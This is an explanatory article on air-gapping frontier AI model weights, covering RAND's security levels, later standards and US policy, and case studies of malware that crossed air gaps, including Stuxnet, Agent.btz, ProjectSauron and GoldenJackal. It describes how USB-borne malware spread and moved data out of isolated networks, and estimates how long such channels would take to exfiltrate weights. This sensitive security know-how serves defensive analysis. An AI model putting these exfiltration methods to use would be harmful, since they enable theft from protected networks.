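# Air-gapped networks for frontier AI model weights

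## What is an air gap, and why is one proposed for AI model weights?

An air-gapped network is a computer network with no connection to any outside network. Data crosses its boundary only when people carry it over, on a disk for example, or pass it through a tightly controlled device. Armed forces, intelligence agencies and nuclear operators have long kept secrets and machinery on such networks. In recent years security researchers have proposed them for AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, because they expect the most capable states to try to steal the weights and doubt that ordinary corporate security would prevent it.

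### Why one copy is enough

A large AI model consists of a fairly short program and a very long list of numbers, called weights. The program sets the architecture, meaning the number and width of the layers of arithmetic and how they connect. The weights start out close to random. During training, the developer's computers process enormous amounts of text and other data, repeatedly adjusting each weight slightly to improve the model's predictions. Nearly everything the model can do afterwards is stored in the weights. For a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, they fill terabytes of storage.

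Training a frontier model costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND that shaped most of the later debate, cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). These prices are old now, but the size of the gap matters more than the exact figures. Someone who has the weights needs only computers to run them on and the model's architecture, which a thief might be able to infer from the structure of the weights. The report's lead author said in an 80,000 Hours interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that the true saving is probably much larger, because the training figures leave out talent and infrastructure. A terabyte-sized model still needs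 a server full of AI chips, which might be an obstacle for a lone criminal but hardly for a state.

The thief also escapes supervision. A company that offers its model over the internet can watch the queries, block the dangerous ones and close accounts, but it can't do this for a copy on somebody else's machines. The NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, has likewise observed that users can run models with openly published weights on their own or rented computers, which limits anyone's ability to monitor misuse.

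The owner of stolen weights cannot get the copy back. Copying leaves the original in place, so the theft may go unnoticed for a long time, and each copy can be copied again at almost no cost. When the French company Mistral chose to release its Mixtral 8x7b model, it used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no one party could control it. A thief could release stolen weights the same way. RAND counted one case by 2024, arguably two, in which a leading model had leaked irreversibly, and cited press reports about models from Meta and Mistral. A stolen copy does become outdated, because the thief gets none of the developer's later improvements.

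Some vendors hope to make stolen copies of weights useless. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, described one attempt, the Weight Custody Manifest from the company OPAQUE, and noted that its public demonstration used synthetic evidence, not real chips. Even a finished version would have a weakness, because chips have to process the weights in readable form at some point, and a thief who captures them in that form can run them anywhere. The defence therefore has to prevent the weights from being stolen.

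### Three arrangements under one name

People use "air gap" for at least three different arrangements, and evidence about one often does not carry over to the others.

In the strict sense, an air-gapped network has no cable, radio link or other channel leading out of it. The machines inside, which may number in the thousands if the network fills a data centre, can be connected to one another, but staff work at terminals within the boundary and move data in and out on physical media. RAND's "completely isolated network" is of this type, in which several people must review and approve anything that leaves, including paper documents, and such transfers should be rare. Software and training data still have to come in and results have to go out, and each transfer gives an attacker an opening.

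A classified network, which a government uses for secret data, usually has more than one site. Devices at each site encrypt traffic before it enters the lines between them, so an eavesdropper on those lines cannot read it. The network has no link to the internet, but its encrypted data does travel outside the sites. The most detailed current proposal for AI developers, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), describes a network of this kind as air-gapped. It allows encrypted links between distant data centres and offices, with two encryptors from different suppliers on each link. Security then depends on the encryptors, their keys and how well the weakest site follows security procedures. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether anyone can adequately secure long-distance links against a state.

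A logical gap is weaker still. The hardware could connect to outside networks, and only software settings, such as firewall rules or the partitions inside a cloud provider's system, prevent it. A logical gap is cheap and quick to set up but easy to undo by mistake. One of RAND's examples is a misconfigured firewall at the bank Capital One that exposed account information for 80,000 customers in 2019. RAND does not accept a logical gap for its highest level of protection. Staff must physically remove or disable cameras, speakers, Wi-Fi modules and USB ports, not just switch them off in the settings.

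Some designs add a one-way gateway, also called a data diode, which is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. A typical one has a light source on the sending side, an optical fibre, and a light sensor on the receiving side. Nothing on the receiving side can emit light back into the fibre, so no software fault or stolen password can reverse the flow.

A one-way gateway protects different things depending on its direction. An inward gateway lets in software or questions but gives the weights no way out. An outward gateway can send activity logs to a separate store that an intruder cannot alter, which is the use RAND intended in 2024. Neither type checks content, so malicious code can enter through an inward gateway, and an outward one will carry weights as readily as logs unless something else limits or inspects the flow. A commercial service needs a path each way because it must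 receive customers' questions and return answers.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

Whether any of this is enough depends on the attacker. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to get at weights, from guessed passwords to military takeover. They sorted attackers into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) and defined a matching security level (SL) for each.

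| Class | People, time and budget for one operation | Typical attacker | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist | SL1 |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hacker looking for easy targets | SL2 |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with access | Crime syndicate, disgruntled employee | SL3 |
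| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Routine operation by a leading intelligence service | SL4 |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | One of the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 |

The experts scored how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each method. The scheme introduces a countermeasure at the lowest level whose attacker has more than roughly a one-in-five chance of succeeding with the method it counters. Systems at the four lower levels are defined as ones that "can likely thwart" their attackers, but the definition of SL5, the top level, is weaker and requires only that a system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of them.

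SL5 keeps every measure from the lower levels and adds several more. All copies of the weights must be kept in extreme isolation, which normally means the completely isolated network for training and for research that uses the weights directly. Protection must match what the US government requires for Top Secret/Sensitive Compartmented Information (TS/SCI), top-secret material that only specially approved people may see, although the company does not need government accreditation. There must be eight independent security layers, compared with two at SL3 and four at SL4, and the security team must believe that each layer would hold even if all the others had failed. Nobody may work on the system alone. If it breaks down, staff may not plug in an outside device to find the fault, even if the repair is urgent.

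In the same chapter, RAND explained that its researchers believed nobody could at present defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state with off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice. Large programs contain flaws that their makers have not found, and states collect these flaws and save them for important targets. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the world's web traffic, had 21 publicly reported high-severity flaws in nine years, and attackers often know of such flaws years before the public does. A defender therefore has to assume that the attacker already has a way in. Cutting the internet connection denies the attacker remote access. If malicious code gets inside anyway, its operators cannot easily control it remotely or pull terabytes of data back out.

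This is expert judgement that nobody has tested by experiment. The interviewees broadly agreed about amateurs and criminals but disagreed about states. Some thought SL3 was enough against every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Outsiders can do little to settle the disagreement because, according to many of the national security experts RAND interviewed, the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public.

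RAND exempted the copies of a model that answer users from its proposed air gap, because customers expect a model to be available online at all times. Later summaries can obscure this exemption. For those copies, RAND suggested a device modelled on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that banks and certificate authorities use to apply a secret key without releasing it. The AI version would hold the weights and answer queries, but have no function for giving the weights out. RAND knew of no such device. It concluded in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

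### Who has taken up the idea since

Actual practice fell short of that target. A report covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* found that neither the data centres nor the AI companies were secure enough to keep state-level attackers from stealing weights. In March 2025, engineers and security strategists set up the SL5 Task Force at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit. It aims to give AI companies the option of switching to SL5 within about six months of deciding to. According to its page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the task force expects that on the default path SL5 will arrive only after AI systems can automate AI research. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has also called for giving companies this option through work on hardware, software, staff and facilities.

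This effort produced the draft standard of March 2026, which aims at readiness by 2028 or 2029. It places the weights in an inner zone, the Weight Enclave, with a physical limit on outgoing data. Thiergart and colleagues also make an economic argument that RAND had not made. They reason that once AI systems do much of the research, a model will earn more by working inside the company than by serving customers, so the company will give up less by cutting off the network. The argument depends on that forecast about revenue.

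Two other groups have considered isolation to protect things other than model weights. Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) argue in *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, for air-gapped AI systems that keep users' data from going to a cloud service, citing data sovereignty, security and privacy. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues extend RAND's scheme to the research ideas behind the models in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, and find that protecting those ideas from the strongest states could also require isolated facilities.

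RAND's position has changed. *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes an SL5 facility that only runs finished models, with strict internal partitions, one-way gateways and mathematical proofs for the critical components. RAND's researchers think it could be built today with proven technology. They also recommend starting on detailed design and prototypes, so their claim is about available parts rather than a working facility. Fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access limit the design to national security work, emergency response and pilot projects, which excludes ordinary commercial services.

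### What the US government has asked for

Federal policy has concentrated on the government's own needs. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. ANSI's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025) lists the Defense Department, the intelligence community, the National Security Council and the standards agency NIST as leaders of that work. The plan's most ambitious wording, that facilities must resist "the most determined and capable nation-state actors", closely matches RAND's SL5. That wording applies to data centres for military and intelligence use, as GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* reported, and does not cover the commercial sites where companies train their models.

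A year later the standards work was at an early stage. NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), an initial public draft from July, analyses threats and security gaps and gives basic recommendations. That autumn, the law firm WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) advised data-centre developers on a growing set of federal requirements, including reviews of foreign investment, a Justice Department data security programme and export controls. Those rules govern who may own a site, where data may go and who may buy the chips, but not how an AI company should isolate its weights.

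Illinois has gone further on theft. From 1 January 2027 it will require large frontier developers to protect weights against theft, tampering and unauthorised access. In *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*, Nee reads this duty as a call for layered controls and monitoring. The question was still open at the federal level at the end of November 2026, when Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, urged the government to stop leaving the security of frontier laboratories to private business judgement.

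### Two tests

An air gap around frontier weights must prevent an attacker with OC5 resources from taking out a usable copy, whether on a disk, over an encrypted link, with an employee's help or along a path that no designer intended. It must also let work on the models continue, which makes theft harder to prevent. Companies train models on very large clusters, their researchers study and modify the weights every day, and their customers expect answers within seconds.

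## How did Stuxnet and Agent.btz cross air gaps?

The public record covers most of the steps by which two pieces of malware, Stuxnet and Agent.btz, got into isolated networks. Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, sabotaged industrial equipment in Iran, most likely the uranium enrichment centrifuges at Natanz. Agent.btz was found in 2008 on the networks that carry the US military's secret and top-secret traffic. Both were worms, programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, and both travelled on USB sticks. The people behind Stuxnet could succeed without receiving any data from the plant, whereas Agent.btz, if spies were using it, was useful to them only once data came back. Someone stealing model weights also has to get data out, and far more of it.

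### Stuxnet's first victims

Programmable logic controllers, which are small dedicated computers, run much industrial machinery. Engineers write a controller's program on a Windows PC with Siemens's Step 7 software, load it by cable and disconnect the PC, after which the controller runs on its own. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, last revised in February 2011, reports that these PCs often have no connection to the internet or even to the plant's internal network. Stuxnet's attackers therefore had to get code onto a machine they could not reach over a network, and the code had to carry everything it needed.

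Each time Stuxnet infected a computer, it added an entry to a log inside itself with the computer's name, its Windows domain (the name of the network it belonged to) and the time. Every copy therefore listed the machines along its path. Symantec collected 3,280 copies and traced about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones, in five organisations that all had a presence in Iran. Symantec did not name the organisations, but the Russian security company Kaspersky did in *Stuxnet* (2014), after analysing more than 2,000 files of its own.

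| Company, as Kaspersky identified it | Business | First infections, by Symantec's count |
|---|---|---|
| Foolad Technic Engineering, Isfahan | Automation for steel and power plants | June 2009, April 2010 |
| Behpajooh, Isfahan | Industrial automation | June 2009, March 2010, May 2010 |
| Neda Industrial Group | Industrial automation | July 2009 |
| Control-Gostar Jahed, Tehran | Industrial control systems | July 2009 |
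| Probably Kala Electric | Centrifuge development | May 2010, on three computers |

The last identification is the least certain, and Kaspersky also considered another company under sanctions, Kala Naft. The other four companies design or install control systems for Iranian industry.

Suppliers like these were useful to the attackers because their staff and files might carry Stuxnet into the plant, and because their office networks held information about plants. Symantec reasoned that the attackers needed the plant's design documents before they could write the code, since every controller is set up differently. It thought an insider or an earlier malicious program might have stolen them. Stuxnet also collected data about Step 7 projects on the machines it infected. Kaspersky thought that Foolad Technic's network must have held drawings and plans for many of Iran's largest industrial enterprises.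 An attacker on that network could learn a good deal about an isolated plant without taking anything out of the plant.

How the worm got into the suppliers is less clear. The attackers compiled the first known 2009 version about 12 hours before it infected a computer at Foolad Technic. Kaspersky concluded that this almost completely rules out a USB stick, because nobody could have carried one to the company that fast. This inference is a little weaker because, as Symantec warned, wrongly set clocks or time zones could distort any of these times. The other nine first infections came six days to four weeks after compilation, which was plenty of time to deliver a stick by hand. Three computers were infected on one day in May 2010. Symantec thought one stick had gone into all three, while Kaspersky concluded only that email was not the main route.

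The evidence is weakest for the last step, from the suppliers into Natanz. Symantec suggested that a willing or unwitting contractor with access to the site, or an insider, brought the worm in, perhaps on a removable drive, but it labelled this scenario speculation. Kaspersky wrote that the attackers chose these companies to get around the missing internet connection, and that this "was probably successful". The recovered logs do not show the worm reaching Natanz. In the copies Kaspersky studied, the 2009 infections at Neda and Control-Gostar Jahed never spread beyond those companies. That proves little either way, since Symantec recovered few copies from June 2009, and no one would have collected a copy that entered the plant and stayed there.

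Since 2019, journalists citing unnamed intelligence officials have also reported that an agent working with Dutch intelligence got the code into Natanz. Their accounts differ on who this person was. The published analyses of the code can neither confirm nor refute the story. It is compatible with the infections at the suppliers, because the attackers may well have tried several routes.

### Sticks, project files and updates

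The copy of Stuxnet that travelled on a USB stick took up little more than half a megabyte, with a main file of about 500 KB, a loader of about 25 KB and four shortcut files of about 4 KB each. Because of a flaw in how Windows handled shortcuts, merely opening the stick's folder started the loader, which hid these files and then started the main program. The code copied itself only to sticks with at least 5 MB free and at least three files already on them, presumably to pick sticks that people were using. It deleted itself from a stick after that stick had infected three computers.

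The first version of Stuxnet to use the shortcut flaw that made it famous dates from March 2010. The June 2009 version relied on autorun, a Windows feature that lets a file on a USB stick tell the computer what to do when someone plugs the stick in. *Jumping the air gap*, a presentation by Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz of the security company ESET, uses this version as an example of malware that people launch without knowing it. The code added a second "Open" command to the stick's menu, which launched the worm and then opened the folder as usual. Iran replaced an unusual number of centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. If Stuxnet was responsible, it must have got in before it used the shortcut flaw, with the help of autorun, which any administrator could have switched off.

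Stuxnet also spread through engineers' project files. Step 7 stores a controller's program in a project folder, which engineers copy and pass around. The worm hid a copy of itself in these folders, choosing only projects used within the last three and a half years and skipping the sample projects that come with the software. When an engineer opened an infected project on another PC, the worm started there. It could also infect projects in zip archives. Stuxnet used this method before it spread by USB stick. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues, describes the oldest version that Symantec has analysed, which was in circulation by November 2007 and spread only through project files.

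Infection through project files is harder to prevent than infection through USB ports. A site can glue its ports shut and ban USB sticks, but if engineers can bring in project files through an approved transfer point, an infected project is the kind of file the transfer point is meant to admit. An AI developer would have the same difficulty with code, datasets, software updates and any other file that a program inside the boundary opens and acts on.

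The attackers could update Stuxnet even on machines they could not reach directly. Each infected computer ran a small server that answered other infected computers on the same local network. When two of them made contact, they compared version numbers, and the one with the newer version sent it to the other. Infected project files also carried updates. A new version brought in on one laptop or in one project would then spread by itself to machines that had never been online. The attackers infected Behpajooh three times in eleven months, each time with a newer version. These updates let them send new instructions into an isolated network, but slowly and in one direction only.

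When an infected computer had internet access, Stuxnet sent its name, domain, network addresses and Windows version to a server in Malaysia or Denmark, along with whether the Siemens software was installed. The servers could send back more programs to run, but Symantec never saw this happen. Symantec began monitoring the traffic on 20 July 2010 and by late September had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 per cent of them in Iran. Most of these infections were accidental. The March 2010 infection at Behpajooh spread a month later to the network of Mobarakeh Steel, Iran's largest steelmaker, and Kaspersky traced that branch as far as companies in Russia and Belarus.

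### What the code did to the centrifuges

Stuxnet did nothing to most of the machines it reached. It looked for one model of Siemens controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters, devices that set the speed of electric motors, from either of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian. The motors had to be running at between 807 and 1,210 Hz. Stuxnet monitored the converters for nearly two weeks before sending them its own commands. It had also replaced the Windows library file that every program used to communicate with the controller, so an engineer who read back the controller's program saw only the original code.

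McDonald and colleagues found that the 2007 version instead closed valves in the enrichment plant, which would have seriously damaged the centrifuges and the enrichment system as a whole. It attacked a different controller, which ran the centrifuges' protection system. Langner, an industrial-security consultant who summarised three years of work on the case in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013), considers this the stealthier of the two attacks. He writes that nobody would ever have discovered it without the later, cruder variant that drew so much attention. The later versions still contained code for that controller, but Symantec found it disabled or unfinished.

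Estimates of the damage Stuxnet caused are uncertain. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) reported that Iran replaced about 1,000 IR-1 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. IR-1 centrifuges break often, but the researchers had not expected so many failures in so short a time, and their preliminary assessment was that Stuxnet could explain them. Stuxnet could have broken anywhere from a small share of the replaced centrifuges to nearly all of them. In 2014, Kaspersky still wrote that nobody knew for certain whether the target had been Natanz or another site, such as the enrichment plant at Fordow.

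Stuxnet needed no outside help once it was in place. According to Symantec, the attackers did not expect the target computer to have internet access, so they built every function needed for the sabotage into the Stuxnet file itself.

### Agent.btz on the US military's secret networks

The official account of Agent.btz comes from William Lynn, then US deputy defence secretary. In *Defending a New Domain*, Lynn (2010) wrote that in 2008 someone plugged an infected flash drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. He wrote that a foreign intelligence agency had put the code on the drive, and that it loaded itself onto a network run by US Central Command and spread undetected on both classified and unclassified systems. According to the Defense Department news story *Lynn: Cyberwarfare Extends Scope of Conflict*, he said in a talk that someone had used a thumb drive to move data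 from the unclassified network to the classified one, and that until then "we did not think our classified networks could be penetrated".

Nakashima (2011), *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response*, a Washington Post investigation based on interviews with about two dozen officials and others who knew the operation, traces how Agent.btz spread to classified US networks. The malware had been circulating on the internet for months as a minor threat. In June 2008 it appeared on the military computers of a NATO government, and in October analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence service, found it on SIPRNet, the network for secret material. It had also infected JWICS, the network for top-secret material. One likely explanation is that a soldier, official or contractor in Afghanistan used a USB stick at an internet café and later plugged it into a classified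 machine. After that, every stick plugged into an infected computer picked up a copy. Investigators collected thousands of sticks, many of them infected, but never identified the first.

Getting data out was more complicated. To steal documents, Agent.btz had to contact a controlling server for instructions on what to take and how to send it, so infected machines kept sending out signals, called beacons. The beacons exposed it when an analyst on an NSA team that searched the government's secure networks for suspicious activity noticed messages going from inside a classified network to an outside address. Such messages would have been hard to spot among the millions on an ordinary office network.

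Kaspersky later found that Agent.btz could also move data by USB stick. When the worm could not reach its server, it saved information about the infected computer and logs of its own activity in a file on the stick. If someone then put the stick into another infected computer, the worm copied the file onto that machine. With enough sticks moving between networks, a file from a classified machine could end up on a machine with an internet connection. Kaspersky estimated that tens of thousands of sticks around the world held such files. People other than those who released the worm could collect them too. Kaspersky's *How Turla and worst breach of U.S. military computers in history* describes a later espionage program, Red October, that had a module for finding these files on USB drives.

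The most reassuring argument about the case is that, without a connection to the public internet, the intruders could not have used the worm's backdoor or even known that it had got in. *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* (Shachtman, 2010) cites this view and notes that SIPRNet and JWICS have only the thinnest of connections to the public internet. This is a good argument about the worm's beacons, but it does not cover files carried out on a USB stick. The files that Kaspersky describes held system information and logs, and nobody has shown that they carried documents.

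### Operation Buckshot Yankee

The clean-up, which the military called Operation Buckshot Yankee, began with a program that ordered Agent.btz to shut down. The worm sent out a beacon to request instructions, and the NSA team wrote the program to recognise the beacon and reply with the order. They wrote it overnight after briefing the NSA's director on 24 October 2008. The next day they drove a server by truck to the agency that runs the military's long-distance networks and tested the program there, and the worm on the server went dormant.

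The military still had to find, disconnect, clean and reformat every infected computer, which took nearly 14 months, according to Shachtman. General Kevin Chilton headed US Strategic Command, which was supposed to play a key part in defending the networks. He later said that he had asked how many computers the military had and could not get an answer in over a month.

In November 2008 the Defense Department banned thumb drives worldwide. IEEE Spectrum's *DoD Confirms Flash Drive Breached its IT Security in 2008* lists digital cameras, handheld computers, printers and network hardware among the other devices the ban covered. The ban was the operation's most unpopular order, because officers in the field used the drives to download combat imagery and share reports. The department relaxed it in February 2010, once other protections were in place. New infections began to fall in early 2009, but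 three years after the breach the Pakistani newspaper Dawn carried a report that new versions of Agent.btz were still troubling US networks.

Officials have never publicly agreed on who was behind Agent.btz. Lynn told Shachtman that the worm "was tied to a foreign intelligence service" but would not name the service. Some of the troops who fought it were unconvinced, partly because it was crude. It was a variant of a worm that Symantec had rated very low risk in 2007. Nakashima's sources suspected Russian intelligence. Former officials told her there was evidence of a Russian role in developing the code, but some thought criminals might have written it. Russia called the accusation groundless.

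It is equally unclear whether any secrets got out. Lynn wrote only that data "could be transferred" to foreign servers. Officials told Nakashima that no evidence had emerged of Agent.btz reaching its controlling server or putting secret documents in enemy hands. An officer who took part in the operation told Shachtman that how much information the worm had grabbed, and whether it got out, "was all unclear". The lack of evidence is less reassuring because the military did not know how many computers it owned, and a file carried out on a USB stick would have left nothing in the network traffic for analysts to find.

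### A small file in, a large one out

Getting in was the easier part of both attacks. Stuxnet was far more elaborate than Agent.btz. It exploited unpatched Windows flaws, and its later versions used stolen digital certificates to look legitimate. But both worms could cross an air gap on a USB stick that someone plugged in during ordinary work, and Agent.btz apparently reached a top-secret network on a stick from an internet café. RAND's warning to assume that a capable state has a way in therefore applies to isolated networks too.

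Once inside, Stuxnet needed no further contact with its owners to break the machines they wanted broken. A similar program inside an AI developer's network could corrupt a training run or damage the weights. It could also prepare a theft, for example by switching off a limit on outgoing data, if that limit existed only in software that the program could alter. But the theft is complete only when a usable copy has left the network, and Stuxnet is weak evidence that a program could get one out. Each copy of Stuxnet did carry out a log, which allowed Kaspersky to name Iranian companies from files it had collected elsewhere, but a log entry was only a few dozen characters long, far smaller than a set of model weights.

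A model with a trillion weights, stored compactly at 4 bits each, takes up 500 GB, nearly a million times the size of the Stuxnet files on a USB stick.

Agent.btz is closer to weight theft than Stuxnet is, but neither of its ways of getting data out would have suited a weight thief. Its beacons could not reach their destination and attracted attention, and the files it wrote to USB sticks were small. In principle, the sticks could carry more. If each held 4 GB of hidden data, 500 GB would take 125 sticks, and each would have to end up in a computer that the thief could read. That might have been possible over a year or two on the military networks of 2008, where people passed thousands of sticks from hand to hand. It would not work on a network where nobody may carry a writable stick out.

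The ban on removable media therefore does more to prevent theft of weights than it could have done to stop Stuxnet. A site that receives files from suppliers must accept some risk from them even if it bans USB sticks, but it has little need to let large amounts of data leave on portable storage. It can also apply RAND's rule that several people approve whatever leaves. The rule has to cover people as well as worms, because pocket-sized drives now hold a terabyte or more. One person who can connect a drive to the right machine and walk out with it can steal data without a worm. Nakashima notes that the new defences after Agent.btz did not prevent the transfer of massive amounts of data from a classified network to WikiLeaks, which the government charged an Army intelligence analyst with carrying out.

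The public knows about both cases because they were noisy, which is a reason to be careful about drawing comfort from them. Stuxnet infected a hundred thousand computers that were not its targets, and Agent.btz kept trying to contact its controllers from a network where no machine should have been contacting the outside. If Langner is right that the valve attack would otherwise have stayed hidden, quieter intrusions may have gone unnoticed elsewhere. Stealing weights is harder to hide because the data has to leave the network. The NSA analyst found Agent.btz from a few stray messages, and only because the analyst's team was assigned to look for traffic that had no reason to exist. Half a terabyte is much easier to spot, provided that somebody is measuring how much data leaves.

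## What does the rest of the record of air-gap malware show?

The Slovak security company ESET (2021) set out to compare every publicly known case of malware built to work across an air gap, going back about 15 years. Its study covers 17 sets of malware, including Stuxnet and Agent.btz, and draws on reports from more than ten organisations as well as some of ESET's own analysis. Four of the 17 came to light in the first half of 2020.

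### ESET's 17 frameworks

Air-gap malware had no precise technical definition, and ESET's researchers debated before settling on one. They counted malware, or a group of components working together (a "framework"), if it set up a hidden offline channel between an isolated computer and the attacker, whether two-way or only outward. This definition would exclude a program that entered an isolated network, broke something and sent nothing back, so ESET's finding that all 17 frameworks served espionage follows partly from how it chose them. Stuxnet qualified because it also collected information about engineering projects, according to SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage*.

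The other findings depend less on the definition. All 17 frameworks attacked Windows, and ESET found no sign of components for any other operating system. All used USB drives to carry data across the gap. Some attacks had allegedly used more exotic channels, such as sound or radio, but ESET knew of no public analysis of one. More than three quarters of the frameworks relied on malicious shortcut files or autorun files, both of which Stuxnet had used on USB drives. Microsoft patched more than ten critical flaws in Windows shortcuts over the decade before the study, so fixing the flaw that Stuxnet had used did not end the method.

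Most of the frameworks are what ESET calls "connected", meaning that the attackers run them remotely through a computer with internet access. They get into this computer by ordinary means, such as an email attachment, a link or a USB worm. When somebody plugs in a USB stick, a component on the computer copies malicious code onto it. Staff carry the stick between this computer and an isolated one as part of their normal work. On the isolated computer, the code runs, looks for files or system details and writes what it finds to a hidden place on the stick. When the stick is plugged into the first computer again, the component there sends the hidden data to the attackers.

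Air-gap malware hides data on USB sticks in different ways. Slides by Dorais-Joncas and Muñoz show a storage area behind an invalid entry in the stick's directory that can hold program modules, commands and stolen data. They also show malware that waits until a program has finished with a Word file and then appends a document to it, so that stolen text could travel inside a file that the user copies for another reason.

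The rarer "offline" frameworks don't use an internet-connected computer. ESET infers that an operator or collaborator on site prepared the USB stick, ran the malware on the isolated machine and later recovered the data.

The malware must first run on the isolated computer. Some frameworks exploited a Windows flaw that let the code start without any action by the user. Others used a decoy document or a doctored software installer to trick the user into starting it. Offline frameworks could rely on a person with physical access to start the code deliberately, which even full patching does not prevent.

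About half of the frameworks could only send data out. Attackers could not update this malware or give it new orders, so they had to decide in advance what it should look for. The two-way frameworks gave them more control, but most accepted only a few commands, such as stealing files whose names matched a pattern or running a program from the USB stick. A developer may split model weights across many storage machines in its own format, so a thief who did not know the layout would probably need a two-way framework. Each command and its response would take as long as someone took to carry a stick in and out.

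Several frameworks were in use for years before anyone exposed them. The oldest sample, from 2005, is of USBStealer, a tool of the espionage group Sednit that researchers first described publicly in 2014. ESET cautions that some of the periods of activity are estimates. Observed activity from most frameworks stopped soon after their exposure, probably because their operators abandoned them. SecurityWeek also raises the possibility that the antivirus software on isolated machines was out of date and could no longer detect them.

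### ProjectSauron's hidden partition

ProjectSauron is the best evidence of how much data such malware could move. Kaspersky discovered it in September 2015, when its software detected strange traffic in a client's network. Kaspersky's *ProjectSauron* reports that the operation had been active since at least June 2011 and had infected more than 30 organisations in Russia, Iran, Rwanda and possibly Italian-speaking countries, including government, military and research bodies. In a few cases the malware got into isolated networks.

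The attackers used USB drives whose visible partition was slightly smaller than it should have been, which left several hundred megabytes free at the end of the disk. The malware used that space for an encrypted partition that Windows did not recognise, with one folder for incoming data and another for outgoing data. Admitting only registered USB devices would not have blocked these drives, because they were genuine devices that the site had registered.

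ProjectSauron stole documents, keystrokes and encryption keys. It particularly targeted an uncommon encryption program that many of the victims used for messages, calls and documents, searching for the program's keys, settings and server addresses. Kaspersky does not say how much data left the isolated networks, but the size of the hidden partition limits how much a drive could carry per trip. At 500 MB a trip, moving the 500 GB of a trillion-weight model would take 1,000 trips, or about four years at one trip every working day.

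The designers could have reserved more space, and drives have grown a great deal since 2011, but a user is more likely to notice a drive that has lost most of its capacity. Kaspersky also says that stealing large volumes of data helped expose earlier espionage groups, and believes that ProjectSauron's designers studied those groups' mistakes. When the malware sent data over the internet disguised as DNS requests, the look-ups that turn website names into addresses, it kept the rate low and sent only descriptions of the infected systems. Someone stealing a frontier model would have to move far more data.

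Kaspersky never learned how the attackers first got into their victims' networks. It also never found the code that took control of the isolated machines. That code must have existed, because a hidden partition cannot start a program by itself. Kaspersky guessed that the operation cost millions of dollars, which would fit an OC4 attacker on RAND's scale and is far less than an OC5 budget.

### GoldenJackal's couriers

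The espionage group GoldenJackal has been active since 2019. Kaspersky began monitoring it in mid-2020 and published the first description of it in 2023. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group, with air-gap-capable tools, targets systems in Europe* (2024) described two further campaigns. (APT, for "advanced persistent threat", is the security industry's term for well-resourced hacking groups, usually ones that work for a state.) The first campaign hit a South Asian embassy in Belarus, starting in August 2019. The second used a new set of tools against a government organisation in an EU country at various times between May 2022 and March 2024.

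ESET worked out most of the cycle at the embassy. It assumes that a worm, which it never recovered, had already infected a computer with internet access. The worm copied itself and a program called GoldenDealer onto any USB drive plugged into that computer, probably disguised as a folder. When a user clicked the false folder on an isolated PC, GoldenDealer installed itself and wrote a list of the PC's running processes, installed programs and user accounts to the drive. Back on the connected PC, GoldenDealer sent the list to the attackers' server, which returned programs to run on the isolated PC. When the drive was next plugged into the isolated PC, GoldenDealer ran them without anyone having to click anything.

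GoldenDealer also identified which USB drives crossed the gap. Every 15 minutes it tried to reach a well-known internet address, and if it got no answer it treated the computer as isolated. It marked each drive by editing the word BOOTMGR in the drive's start-up area, changing the first O to a zero on a connected computer and the second O on an isolated one. It used only drives that carried both marks, so the attackers did not need to know in advance which drives embassy staff carried back and forth.

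What they stole is less clear. The malware was certainly designed to collect descriptions of the isolated PCs. ESET also saw a program called GoldenRobo on the connected PC, where it took files from USB drives and uploaded them. Some other component must have copied files from the isolated PC to the drive, but ESET did not observe it, so the contents and size of the stolen data are unknown.

At the EU organisation, the attackers used some infected computers to collect and process files, and others to pass on commands or send the files out. ESET describes this toolset as capable of targeting isolated systems, but that does not establish how many isolated machines it reached. ESET could not attribute the group to a state, though it saw a weak hint that some of the group's developers speak Russian.

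### USB malware in 2025 and 2026

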